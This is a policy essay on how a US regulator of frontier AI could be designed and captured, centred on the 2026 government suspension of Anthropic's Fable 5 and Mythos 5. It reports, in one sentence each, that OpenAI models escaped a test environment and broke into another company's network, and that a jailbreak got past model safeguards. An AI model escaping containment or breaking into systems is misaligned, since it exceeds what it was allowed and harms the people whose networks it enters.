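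On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using either model, whether they were abroad or in the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The European Union lost access to Mythos days after Anthropic had offered it, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm with developers in Canada, sued the government.

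Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company argued that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new frontier models. It still wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

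### Private negotiations with Anthropic and OpenAI

White House officials at first told WIRED that Anthropic would have to guarantee that nobody could bypass the safeguards on any of its frontier models. Security experts thought this might be impossible, and the officials later settled for less. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for about 100 vetted American companies, federal agencies and national laboratories, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

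In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also commits the company to giving the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, reporting serious jailbreaks quickly, and providing staff and computing power for joint research. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if the company falls short.

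These terms came out of private talks, and Anthropic had strong reasons to accept them. It had filed to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that open hostility with the administration, or the risk of officials switching the models off again, could have obstructed the share sale. A company in that position can't easily wait months for a court ruling, even if it expects to win.

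OpenAI gave way sooner, and on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-vetted partners, at the White House's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned to open the model to everyone. OpenAI released the model widely in early July, and Altman described the process as "very productive". The White House maintained that it had neither approved nor disapproved the release, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026).

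### Why critics on the left and right called this licensing

By late summer, critics who disagreed on most other issues had concluded that the United States had de facto licensing. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the order against Anthropic implicitly threatened every developer that followed. OpenAI changed its launch plans two weeks after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, so its consent is weak evidence that the system is voluntary.

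Brown, who writes for the libertarian magazine Reason, argued that the disclaimer in the June order "means nothing" if officials can restrict a model after its release whenever they become alarmed. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised the "centralization of control over advanced computation". Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan, said the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret, even to the administration itself". Ball had an interest in the matter because he was about to take a job at OpenAI, but he was not a natural opponent of the administration.

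The White House is formally correct that no rule requires approval, but when Anthropic refused officials' request to withdraw its models, the Commerce Department imposed the controls. This seems enough to justify the label for models with strong hacking abilities. It is less certain that the label fits other frontier models, because the evidence comes from two companies and one kind of risk.

The arrangement was in one way worse for developers than a licence, which normally gives its holder some assurance that the product can stay on the market. Anthropic spent weeks testing Fable's safeguards with the government before the launch, but three days after the launch it could no longer offer the model.

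The Center for American Progress also describes how a president could exploit such a system. Officials could name the Republican National Committee a "trusted partner" before an election, give it the newest models and refuse them to the Democrats, all in secret. They could also delay one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These examples are hypothetical, but no published rule would prevent either.

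The critics disagree about the remedy. The Center for American Progress would let Congress give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Brown doubts that Congress could write neutral rules, and expects favouritism whenever a president or the Pentagon can block models. The Brennan Center comes closest to Khanna's proposal, pointing out that only Congress could establish and fund an independent authority to test and potentially license advanced models.

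### The government's reasons

The administration had grounds for concern. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so Fable's safeguards were all that kept the public from abilities that Anthropic had called too dangerous to release in April. An official who hears within days of the launch that someone has bypassed those safeguards has good reason to act before all the facts are known. Sacks said the order was about keeping people from a "cyber weapon" and wrote that the administration wanted to lift it as soon as possible. The administration lifted it after 18 days. Even the Center for American Progress concedes that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

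The order also had a plausible legal basis. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor whom Brown quotes, explains that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The government had never before used the act to control access to an AI model. The act may also explain the order's odd focus on foreigners. If the jailbreak was dangerous, American criminals could have used it too, but export law targets foreigners, and Congress had passed no law about unsafe models in general.

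The technical evidence does not seem to justify the level of concern. Anthropic found that several older models, including Kimi K2.7 from a Chinese company, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could also write the one piece of exploit code. Anthropic has an interest in these results, but it says the Commerce Department's testing center examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with what the Amazon report contained.

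Some observers suspected that the June order was revenge. Lin had found in March that the Pentagon was probably punishing Anthropic for its speech, and the day after the order Hegseth boasted online of having thrown the company out "forever". Sacks denied any connection. The request to OpenAI is some evidence that he was right, since OpenAI had no such feud with the administration and still had to limit its release. But the Commerce Department did not publish its reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have treated another company's jailbreak the same way.

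### From August to October

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, and declined to publish it. On 3 August five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials about AI oversight (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). They argued that the government could not be passive about abilities like those of the OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment in July and broken into another company's network.

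The senators asked the administration nine questions and requested answers within 30 days. They wanted to know what standard officials use to judge a model too dangerous, which laws they rely on, who decides, and how a company can see the evidence, reply to it and appeal. They also asked about changes to a model that officials request informally while raising the possibility of export controls, and how the government records such requests. The senators warned that unpredictable controls help China. They wrote that the share price of one blacklisted Chinese AI lab roughly doubled after the 12 June order.

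On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Bessent and Vice President JD Vance among its other members. Clayton and Bessent are political appointees, and Vance was elected on Trump's ticket, so the new body is not insulated from the president. It is probably also less likely than a civilian agency to publish its standards, because an intelligence chief leads it.

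### Would an insulated regulator have done better?

In 2026, political appointees were able to switch a frontier model off and on again without a published standard or a public record of their reasons. No insulated regulator faced the same choice, so we can't tell from these events whether insulated officials would have decided better.

The two actions against Anthropic make a more useful comparison. The law at issue in Lin's court required Hegseth to make a written determination, find that no milder measure would do, and notify Congress before designating the company. The department admitted procedural errors, but these duties still produced a record, and Lin could compare the four-page memo with the facts. The June order came with no public explanation and ended in private talks. The duty to give reasons that a judge can examine seems to have mattered a great deal, and Congress could impose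 it on a commerce secretary as easily as on an independent commission.

Insulation did play a part, though, because federal judges serve for life, and Lin could rule against the president without risking dismissal. The appeals judges in Washington had the same protection but reached the opposite result on a closely related designation. Life tenure did not settle how far either court should trust the Pentagon on a question of national security.

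An insulated regulator would probably have made revenge seem a less plausible motive, but it would not necessarily have known more about the jailbreak. The federal cybersecurity agency had lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center. The Commerce Department's testing center had an operating budget of $15 million, while the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it needed $84 million a year. A commission with the same resources would have had to rely on Amazon for the accusation and on Anthropic for the defence. If the commission's statute had let it act by confidential letter, Anthropic might have learned no more about the case against it than it did on 12 June.

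## How could the regulator become a centre of power?

In June 2026, officials whom the president could dismiss at will took Anthropic's models offline, and many people concluded that someone more independent should hold the power to do that. Critics of an insulated regulator conclude that nobody should hold it, and that officials the president cannot dismiss would be even harder to stop. They argue that even an honest commission could end up making decisions that nobody else can block or reverse. The risk that lobbyists or a party could take over the agency is a separate danger.

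### An office that every developer needs

A developer that fails to get a licence for a frontier model has nowhere else to apply in the same country, whereas a business that one bank turns down can try another. This gives the licensing body influence even if it never refuses anyone. A developer with a finished model loses money every week it waits for a licence, so it will try to find out what the commissioners want and offer it before they ask.

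Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, describes a mild form of this in his August 2026 essay *Locked Down*. He expects that once officials see models before release, they will be able to hold a model back without forbidding it, by taking longer over the tests, returning calls a few days late and letting the release date slip. A company can challenge a refusal in court, but short delays are much harder to challenge. Leicht expects that developers will later have to ask permission before they release a system, and that officials will often refuse.

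If an ordinary department delays a company, the company can complain to the White House, and the president can overrule or replace the official responsible. Protecting a regulator's officials from removal weakens this remedy. The protection is meant to keep donors from using the same route to jump the queue, but it also makes it harder for a company with a fair complaint to get relief.

Congress could limit the regulator's power to delay models by setting a deadline for the tests, though this would let some untested models through. It could also require the regulator to give written reasons for any refusal and let a court review them.

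### Howard's argument about restricted access

Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, objected to licensing because a licensing board would be "potentially the most powerful group in the world". *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) was a reply to a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for frontier models.

He argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can serve almost any purpose, so nobody can guarantee that its users will do no harm. If a regulator insists on a guarantee, companies can only comply by keeping the model to themselves and selling a restricted service, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. People inside those companies still have the full model and can retrain it for new tasks, study its internal workings and use it to build a better one, so their lead over everybody else grows.

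People who want power then have strong reasons to get hold of a full model. They can steal one, train their own (Howard put the cost at about $100 million) or find a job at the company or in the government department that makes the decisions. Howard fears that the resulting gap in power could destroy society. He would rather regulate risky uses, such as those in medicine, and make people disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He would also support open models so that many more people can work on defences.

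The imbalance he describes has since appeared without a licensing board. Anthropic itself chose which organisations could use Mythos. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the practice to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. Licensing might make the imbalance permanent, but even without licensing, companies will restrict access whenever they consider a model dangerous or see a commercial advantage in doing so.

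Howard's further claim, that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it, now looks too simple. The OpenAI models that broke into another company's network in July 2026 did so during testing, so a law that covered only products on the market would not have applied to them.

Forethought proposes preventing exclusive access by sharing models with selected outsiders, but whoever selects the outsiders could favour some people over others. Open models, which Howard advocates, avoid that problem, but they would give criminals the same hacking tools as everyone else.

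### Patel's argument about vague safety terms

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, attacked AI regulation in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, published in March 2026, soon after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. He predicts that within 20 years AI will make up 99 percent of the workforce in the armed forces, the government and private companies. If he is right, whoever decides what AI systems may refuse to do will have power over nearly all the work in the country.

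Patel accepts the usual reason for regulation, which is that safety work slows a company down, so a careful company falls behind unless its rivals have to do the same work. He objects to the terms that an AI safety law would rely on, such as "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk", "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk", because a government could make them mean whatever it wanted. It could call a model manipulative for telling users that the president's tariffs are a mistake, or treat a model's refusal to help with mass surveillance as a threat to national security. It could also call it an autonomy risk if a developer trained a model to refuse unconstitutional orders. Patel concludes that such a law would hand a power-hungry leader "a fully loaded bazooka".

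Supporters of a regulator should worry most about the example of unconstitutional orders. One safeguard they want is models that refuse to help a leader seize power, and a hostile regulator could ban such models in the name of safety.

As evidence, Patel points to what officials had already done with laws unrelated to AI. Congress wrote the supply chain law in 2018 to keep parts made by Huawei, a Chinese company, out of military equipment. The Defense Production Act, which Hegseth also threatened to use, was written in 1950 to keep steel mills and ammunition factories running during the Korean War. Patel expects that a government willing to stretch these laws would do much worse with one designed to control AI. He also cites the Patriot Act of 2001, which let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation. The NSA used that word to justify collecting every phone record in America.

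Patel would instead ban specific destructive acts, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws against government abuses such as AI-powered mass surveillance. He admits that some regulation is probably inevitable and that he doesn't know how to design a regulator that would not tempt a would-be despot. His view also depends on his expectation that many competing companies will have powerful AI. He says that if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, it should not be a private company. Patel calls Anthropic naive for urging regulation, but the company did not change its position. In June Amodei wrote that the first steps towards regulation were at least a year behind the technology.

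Courts can limit how far officials stretch a law, but their record since March is mixed. Judge Lin found the first designation of Anthropic unlawful, while the appeals court in Washington upheld the second. Narrower wording in the law would restrain officials more. Nobody could use ControlAI's proposed threshold of 10^25 computing operations to punish a company for its model's answers about tariffs. However, manipulation would be much harder to measure with a number, and any fixed threshold may soon be out of date.

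Vague terms could also cause trouble without a despot. If commissioners sincerely believed that certain political opinions were harmful, companies that shared their outlook would find it easier to get approval. Rules on conflicts of interest would not prevent this, because nobody would have bribed or taken over the commission. If commissioners were protected from removal, voters who disliked their definition of harm could elect a new president and still wait years for new commissioners, unless Congress changed the law.

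### Wiblin's answer to the charge of inconsistency

Patel's essay was part of a wider argument about whether people who wanted AI regulation could consistently object to the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote that everybody who had favoured government control of AI was now against it. Rob Wiblin replied on the podcast of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026). He had called for government oversight of AI for years, so Andreessen's charge applied to him.

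Wiblin compares the government to a fire chief with the power to close streets for public safety. Someone who supports that power can still object if the chief closes streets at random and demands bribes to let people through. He thinks the charge of hypocrisy comes from reducing a complicated subject to whether the government should have more control or less. People also care how the government uses its control, and may support a procedure in general while opposing its result in a particular case.

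This answers the charge of hypocrisy but not Patel's point that a corrupt chief may later inherit the power. The comparison also shows what removal protection would change. It would not protect a chief who takes bribes, because bribery is malfeasance, one of the usual grounds for dismissal, but it would protect one who closes streets for honest but foolish reasons. An insulated regulator is therefore more likely to leave the public stuck with bad judgement than with provable corruption.

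Patel is more afraid of the leader who inherits the powers than of the officials who run the regulator day to day. Supporters of insulation can therefore use his argument, since a president can misuse a regulator only if its members obey. Wiblin similarly argues that a far-sighted defence secretary might welcome limits on the use of AI in military contracts because they would also bind a less scrupulous successor.

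Insulation would give only partial protection against the leader Patel has in mind. Staggered terms could make a new president who respected the rules wait until the third year for a majority, which would give Congress, the courts and midterm voters time to react. But a party that won two presidential elections in a row would still get its majority, along with all the powers that an earlier Congress had thought safe in independent hands. The delay would also disappear if the courts let presidents dismiss commissioners at will.

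### Secret tests and early access

Secrecy makes all of these powers harder to challenge. Trump's June executive order made early government access to models voluntary, but Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's classified assessment and may never learn the result. Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute think tank, wrote that being labelled a covered frontier model "isn't voluntary at all".

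The framework that followed in August was not much clearer. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define state of the art. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), the public and much of the industry do not know which models it covers or who the "trusted partners" are. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), published in September, reported that companies at the White House meeting could not scan or photograph the document and had to rely on memory. The framework is not classified, but a White House official said in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that this did not oblige the government to "broadcast" it to everyone.

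Some of this secrecy is justified because a published test could help foreign hackers work out what the government can detect, as Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, acknowledges. But Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that the order goes much further. It does not require an unclassified summary for Congress, gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, and prevents the public from getting the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. By contrast, agencies that approve drugs or check car safety work with some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that courts and journalists can eventually examine.

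A regulator can demand access to models without this much secrecy. RUSI contrasts the American order with the European Union's AI Act, which publicly states when the EU's AI Office may request information from developers and evaluate their models.

Early access to models is also valuable in itself. The NSA, which decides which models are dangerous, also wants to use them. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models", according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). The NSA was already using a version of Mythos to test American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. A civilian regulator would not run hacking operations, but its staff would know before almost anyone else what the next models could do. That knowledge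 would be very valuable to investors, and to any politician who wanted to prepare for a new model before opponents heard of it.

Removal protection is riskiest when combined with secrecy. Voters and journalists cannot judge evidence they have never seen, and a court may hear only the government's side. Patel notes that the NSA's collection of phone records continued for years with the approval of a secret court. The president can demand to see classified evidence and dismiss the official who relied on it, but removal protection would take away the threat of dismissal. The usual American example of the danger is J. Edgar Hoover, who ran the FBI for decades and kept secret files. If Congress wants a regulator that is protected from removal and allowed to keep secrets, it needs to give another body, such as a congressional committee with its own technical staff, full access to those secrets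 and the power to act on what it finds.

### Leicht's warning about security agencies

In March 2025 Leicht still thought the United States could avoid putting its security agencies in charge of AI. He observed in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* that AI contracts were a tiny part of the defence budget and that Trump had presented a $500 billion investment in data centres almost entirely as a civilian project. He warned that control by security agencies would be hard to reverse, because officials could dismiss outside experts as ignorant of secret capabilities and avoid public accountability for decisions by calling them matters of national security.

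By August 2026 he considered such control inevitable and was looking for ways to limit the damage. In *Locked Down* he calls the NSA a "vital node of power" because it defines which models fall under the national security authorities. He does not think anyone planned this. Officials worry first about jailbreaks, then about foreign companies copying American models, then about thieves stealing them, and each worry leads to a new restriction. Officials often overreact at first and soften the restriction after protests, but part of it stays in force. Most people approve at the time because the risk is real. In the dispute over Fable 5, for example, the Commerce Department lifted its export controls, but the promises it had obtained from Anthropic remained.

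Leicht's warning is mainly about which part of the government holds the power. He wants to keep civilian agencies involved, give whistleblowers more protection, and create an investigator of AI accidents that could demand evidence but not issue rules. He also wants Congress to pass a modest law soon, because laws written after a disaster tend to give the executive more power. The Patriot Act is his example. An insulated civilian commission with public procedures would address several of these concerns.

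A commission could still expand in the same way. Each accident would give its members a reason to ask for more powers, and they would know more about the danger than the legislators deciding whether to grant them. If the commission also had long terms and its own income from fees, neither the president nor the committee that writes the budget could easily restrain it. The main safeguard is that an agency has only the powers a statute gives it, and Congress can make those powers expire unless it votes to renew them.

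Agencies can also shrink. The Trump administration tried to lay off most of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's staff, and Hickok cites reports that the administration told the Commerce Department's AI testing center to stop publishing its assessments. In 2026 the same fears about AI led to a bigger role for the NSA but left the civilian testers struggling. The president's preferences seem to have mattered at least as much as any tendency of agencies to expand.

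### Tabarrok and his critics

In *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), who blogs about economics and progress, argues that people worried about AI destroying humanity should be especially wary of regulation. He says governments have poor incentives to prevent such a disaster, because most of the harm would fall on foreigners and future generations, who do not vote in the next election. He says they also have strong incentives to build AI weapons and to protect well-organised groups, such as copyright holders, from competition. He expects regulation to slow useful AI while governments press ahead with the dangerous kinds. He believes this happened with nuclear technology, where governments restricted civilian power stations but raced each other to build bombs.

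He adds that even successful campaigners cannot control what happens to the laws they win. The American environmental movement of the 1970s won the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires reviews of federal projects. Tabarrok says oil, gas and highways later got exemptions that solar farms, wind farms and high-speed rail did not, so a law meant to protect the environment now holds back clean energy.

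The post drew 41 comments on the forum LessWrong, many of them critical. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, replied that supporters of regulation know it often goes wrong but believe that leaving advanced AI unregulated would be worse. He wanted narrow rules, above all one requiring companies to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret project. He thought such rules would reduce the risk of totalitarianism. Wei Dai, who had arguably lived under a totalitarian government, also feared that advanced AI would make totalitarianism more likely, and supported a pause to give people time to prevent it.

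Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was closer to Tabarrok. He thought the strict regulation favoured by people who consider disaster very likely had a significant chance of causing one, either through totalitarianism or because governments would be worse than companies at making AI safe. Another commenter, cousin_it, asked why anyone who distrusts politicians for thinking only as far as the next election would trust companies that think only as far as the next quarter. Tabarrok answered that owners care about the future because it affects the sale price of their property. A farmer about to retire will not ruin the soil, since that would lower the price of the farm. But this answer doesn't cover harm to outsiders. If an AI company caused a disaster, its value would fall by less than the total harm, especially if the company did not survive.

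Insulating the regulator from electoral pressure would address part of Tabarrok's complaint, because commissioners with long terms can think past the next election. But they would still have little reason to care about foreigners, and a civilian commission would probably have no authority over the military projects that worry him most.

Leaving the industry unregulated has also come to look worse since 2024. In a September 2026 essay, Leicht describes AI companies moving so fast that the government can no longer keep up, which leaves "a handful of companies" in control. He proposes placing independent evaluators inside the companies and having the White House call chief executives when something goes wrong. He admits that this would replace one objectionable concentration of power with another, but considers it a decent trade.

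### A regulator staffed by AI

The size of an agency's staff has always limited how much it can monitor. The Commerce Department's small testing center, for example, could not watch every developer all the time even if the law allowed it to. AI could remove this limit. Patel estimates that AI could already monitor all 100 million surveillance cameras in the United States, checking one frame from each every ten seconds, for about $30 billion a year, and he expects the cost to fall by a factor of ten each year. A regulator could use the same technology to read every log at every AI company. Leicht fears that a government could use the best AI to track everybody else's chips and models and so keep its lead indefinitely.

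Replacing staff with AI systems would make the regulator better at its job, but it would also weaken a check on the regulator. The main argument for having a regulator is that leaders are dangerous when AI replaces the people who might refuse their orders, and that applies to commissioners too. A commissioner who wants to bury a report or invent a reason to reject a model currently needs help from lawyers and engineers, one of whom may object or talk to a journalist. With a staff of obedient AI systems, a few people at the top could do it alone, and removal protection would make them harder to dismiss. No agency works like this yet, so the danger is a forecast. Congress could prepare for it by requiring human officials to sign important decisions and by giving outside auditors access to the agency's own AI systems.

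A regulator also has no army, so it would have to ask a court for help if a company ignored its orders. The marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president. A commission that tried to govern the country through its control of AI would therefore depend on the same officials the law had insulated it from. This is a strong reason to think a regulator would be less dangerous than a president with the same powers.

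That reassurance would weaken if the law gave the regulator direct technical control, such as a switch to shut down a company's data centres remotely. The regulator could then enforce its decisions before a judge had heard the case. It would be safer to leave the switch with the company and let the regulator order its use, because the company's engineers would have to carry out the order.

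## Who could capture the regulator?

Even an honest regulator would hold a lot of power if it decided who may release a frontier model. A captured regulator would use that power on behalf of others, for example the AI companies, a political faction or the small group of experts who know how to evaluate the models. Shielding the regulator from the president does little to prevent capture by the companies. It slows capture by a faction, but also slows any attempt to undo what the faction has done. It probably makes capture by experts more likely, because elected politicians are one of the few outside checks on what experts believe.

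### What counts as capture

*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) distinguishes a broad meaning of capture from a narrow one. In the broad sense, special interests capture the state whenever they affect what it does, including how it sets taxes. In the narrow sense, a regulated monopoly manipulates the agency that is supposed to control it. Neither fits AI very well. The broad meaning, though often used, covers almost everything a lobbyist achieves, and the narrow one requires a monopoly, which no AI company has.

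Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, use a more practical test for capture, under which a policy must harm the public interest and industry must have brought it about by influencing policymakers. Neither a bad rule that officials thought up by themselves nor a good rule that a company lobbied for would count. An AI regulator will need to talk to companies, because they know their models best, so contact alone doesn't prove capture.

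### How companies capture an agency

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. He reasoned that a powerful industry would want rules rather than money because a subsidy attracts newcomers, who then claim a share of it, while control over entry keeps them out. He predicted that every industry with enough political power would seek such control.

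His examples are a problem for supporters of licensing. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in one new major carrier since its creation in 1938. The number of federally licensed trucking companies fell for decades, even though the freight they carried grew enormously and more than 5,000 applications came in each year. The airline board and the Interstate Commerce Commission, which licensed the truckers, were both independent commissions, but their distance from the president did not help applicants. A licence for frontier models would give a regulator the same kind of control over entry.

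A rival industry can also capture a regulator. In the early 1930s, railways were losing short-distance freight to trucks, and every state limited how much a truck could weigh. Stigler compared the states and found stricter limits where rail journeys were shorter, which is where trucks threatened the railways most. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists schools, universities, healthcare, finance, lawyers and media companies among the groups whose income AI threatens. Any of them might ask a central regulator for protection. Ball adds that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors.

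Stigler's general claim goes too far, as a critique in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argues. His own evidence shows that the biggest firms do not always win. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries could import 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day, and the largest only 3.8 percent, because small firms had more influence in politics than in the market. His colleague Sam Peltzman later defended a milder version of the theory. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Peltzman accepts that safety rules can do good on balance and still favour large firms. For example, an established company can afford the high cost of proving that a drug is safe more easily than a small one can. Peltzman's version is probably the better guide to AI, where expensive tests could be worth having and still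 protect the leading developers.

Insulating a regulator from the president leaves companies with most of their ways to influence it. Barkow, in the Texas Law Review (2010), describes four, none of which removal protection blocks. Companies have the money and organisation to watch an agency closely and challenge every decision that hurts them, which the public cannot do. They contribute to the campaigns of the legislators who oversee the agency. They may later employ its officials. They also hold information that the agency needs. Arthur Levitt chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, from 1993 to 2001. By his account, members of Congress constantly threatened to cut its budget if it pursued aggressive rules.

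Removal protection closes one route to capture, in which a company asks the president to rein in the agency. That has some value after the events of 2026. But Barkow notes that Congress tends to grant the protection when the opposing party holds the presidency, which suggests that legislators care more about limiting the president's influence than industry's.

She proposes other defences, including a role for state officials and a public advocate inside the agency who argues against the industry. Some of these are much easier to build into a new agency than to add later. In *Agency Hygiene*, a reply to her article, Bagley (2010) points out that correcting a captured agency takes good information about the capture and the political will to act, and that Congress might take a very long time to find them.

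### Evidence from AI policy

Wei and his co-authors looked for these routes in AI policy in January and February 2024, when the United States had no binding federal rules for general-purpose AI. They held 17 interviews with experts, one of them with a group. Most of the experts worked at universities, research organisations, think tanks and advocacy groups. One was a congressional staffer, another was a former staffer, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose models. The researchers showed each expert a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

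| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence through universities and researchers | 10 |
| Controlling what officials find out | 9 |
| The status of technical experts and executives | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Agenda-setting includes the argument that regulation would mean losing a race with China. It also includes cases where officials use a company's own safety policy as the starting point for a law. One expert with experience in Congress said that companies like to argue about technical details because they know them better than anybody in government and usually win.

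Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured AI policy, and most feared rules that were too weak. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One thought such regulatory barriers made no sense when a training run already cost a billion dollars. Another said developers were not seeking them because their products were not yet commercially successful. The second reason no longer holds, because by August 2026 Anthropic alone was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, and the leading companies now have far more to protect.

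The study records informed opinion from early 2024. The researchers did not choose the experts at random, and they asked about influence on lawmakers because no regulator existed for companies to capture. News coverage from 2023 to 2025 is consistent with the experts' views. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) examined 100 articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, and counted 249 cases that fitted known patterns of corporate capture. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common. But a company can make that claim sincerely, and sometimes correctly, so the count measures how hard companies tried to influence policy, not whether their efforts led to bad policy.

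Before an American agency issues a rule, it usually has to invite written comments from the public and consider them. Some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies use this process to bury officials in technical material that nobody else can match. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, November 2026) tested this directly, using the comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten federal agencies. Removing short comments, form letters and duplicates left 2,664, and AI models extracted the sources each one cited.

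Businesses cited fewer sources than most other groups. In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research about eight times as often as businesses, which relied mostly on websites. Many commenters cited their own work, but 38 organisations accounted for 55 percent of the self-citations. The 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations.

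Tran and colleagues conclude that comments alone give little support for the idea of information capture. That seems right but is only mildly reassuring, because they could not tell whether the citations changed any official's mind, and many of the proposals have not led to rules. Citation counts also don't show what a company left out. The experts in the 2024 interviews who complained about control of information mostly meant that companies withhold it, for example by not disclosing how a model was trained. The best protection against that is to give the regulator the power to inspect models and records directly.

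### How a faction could take over the board

A political faction would capture the regulator by appointing its members, so the risk depends partly on how many seats a president can fill in a four-year term. Suppose a board has *n* seats with evenly staggered terms of *T* years, and every member serves a full term. A president then fills 4*n*/*T* seats in four years. That is about 2.9 seats on a five-seat board with seven-year terms, and two on a seven-seat board with fourteen-year terms.

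| Board | Seats filled in four years | Time a new president needs to appoint a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seats, 5-year terms | 4 | 2 to 3 years |
| 5 seats, 7-year terms | 2.9 | 2.8 to 4.2 years |
| 7 seats, 14-year terms | 2 | 6 to 8 years |

The first row matches the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the last matches the Federal Reserve. In the middle row, a seat opens every 1.4 years, so the third vacancy, which gives the president a majority, comes between 2.8 and 4.2 years after inauguration, depending on when the first one falls. About six presidents in seven would get a majority within a single term, though often only near the end. With fourteen-year terms, a party would have to win two elections in a row to get one.

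The same delay entrenches a faction that has already taken over, without any rule-breaking. Say a president fills three of the five seats with loyalists and then loses the election. The two members from before that presidency finish their terms first, and replacing them leaves the loyalists with a majority. The first loyalist leaves at least three years into the new presidency. On the fourteen-year board, a party that fills four seats in eight years keeps its majority for at least six more, so the successor would have to win re-election to get it back.

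Early resignations weaken both effects. If members of the seven-seat board leave after seven years on average, a president fills four seats, a majority, in one term instead of two. Members can also time their departures, and one who sympathises with the current president has a reason to leave before the next election. Statutes often let a replacement serve only the rest of the departing member's term, which limits how long a president can benefit from a resignation.

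Party-balance rules do little to delay a new majority, but they can make an existing one much easier to reverse. Without such a rule, a two-term president could fill all five seats on a board with staggered seven-year terms, and a successor from the other party would need three vacancies to gain a majority. If the law caps each party at three seats, the successor inherits two allies and needs to replace only one member. That could happen within 1.4 years if the first term to end belongs to a member of the old majority.

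Party labels predict votes fairly well. Barkow cites a study that attributed about 75 percent of split decisions at the Federal Communications Commission to partisanship. But a president can sometimes find a member of the other party who agrees with the administration about AI, and a rule about party membership cannot prevent that.

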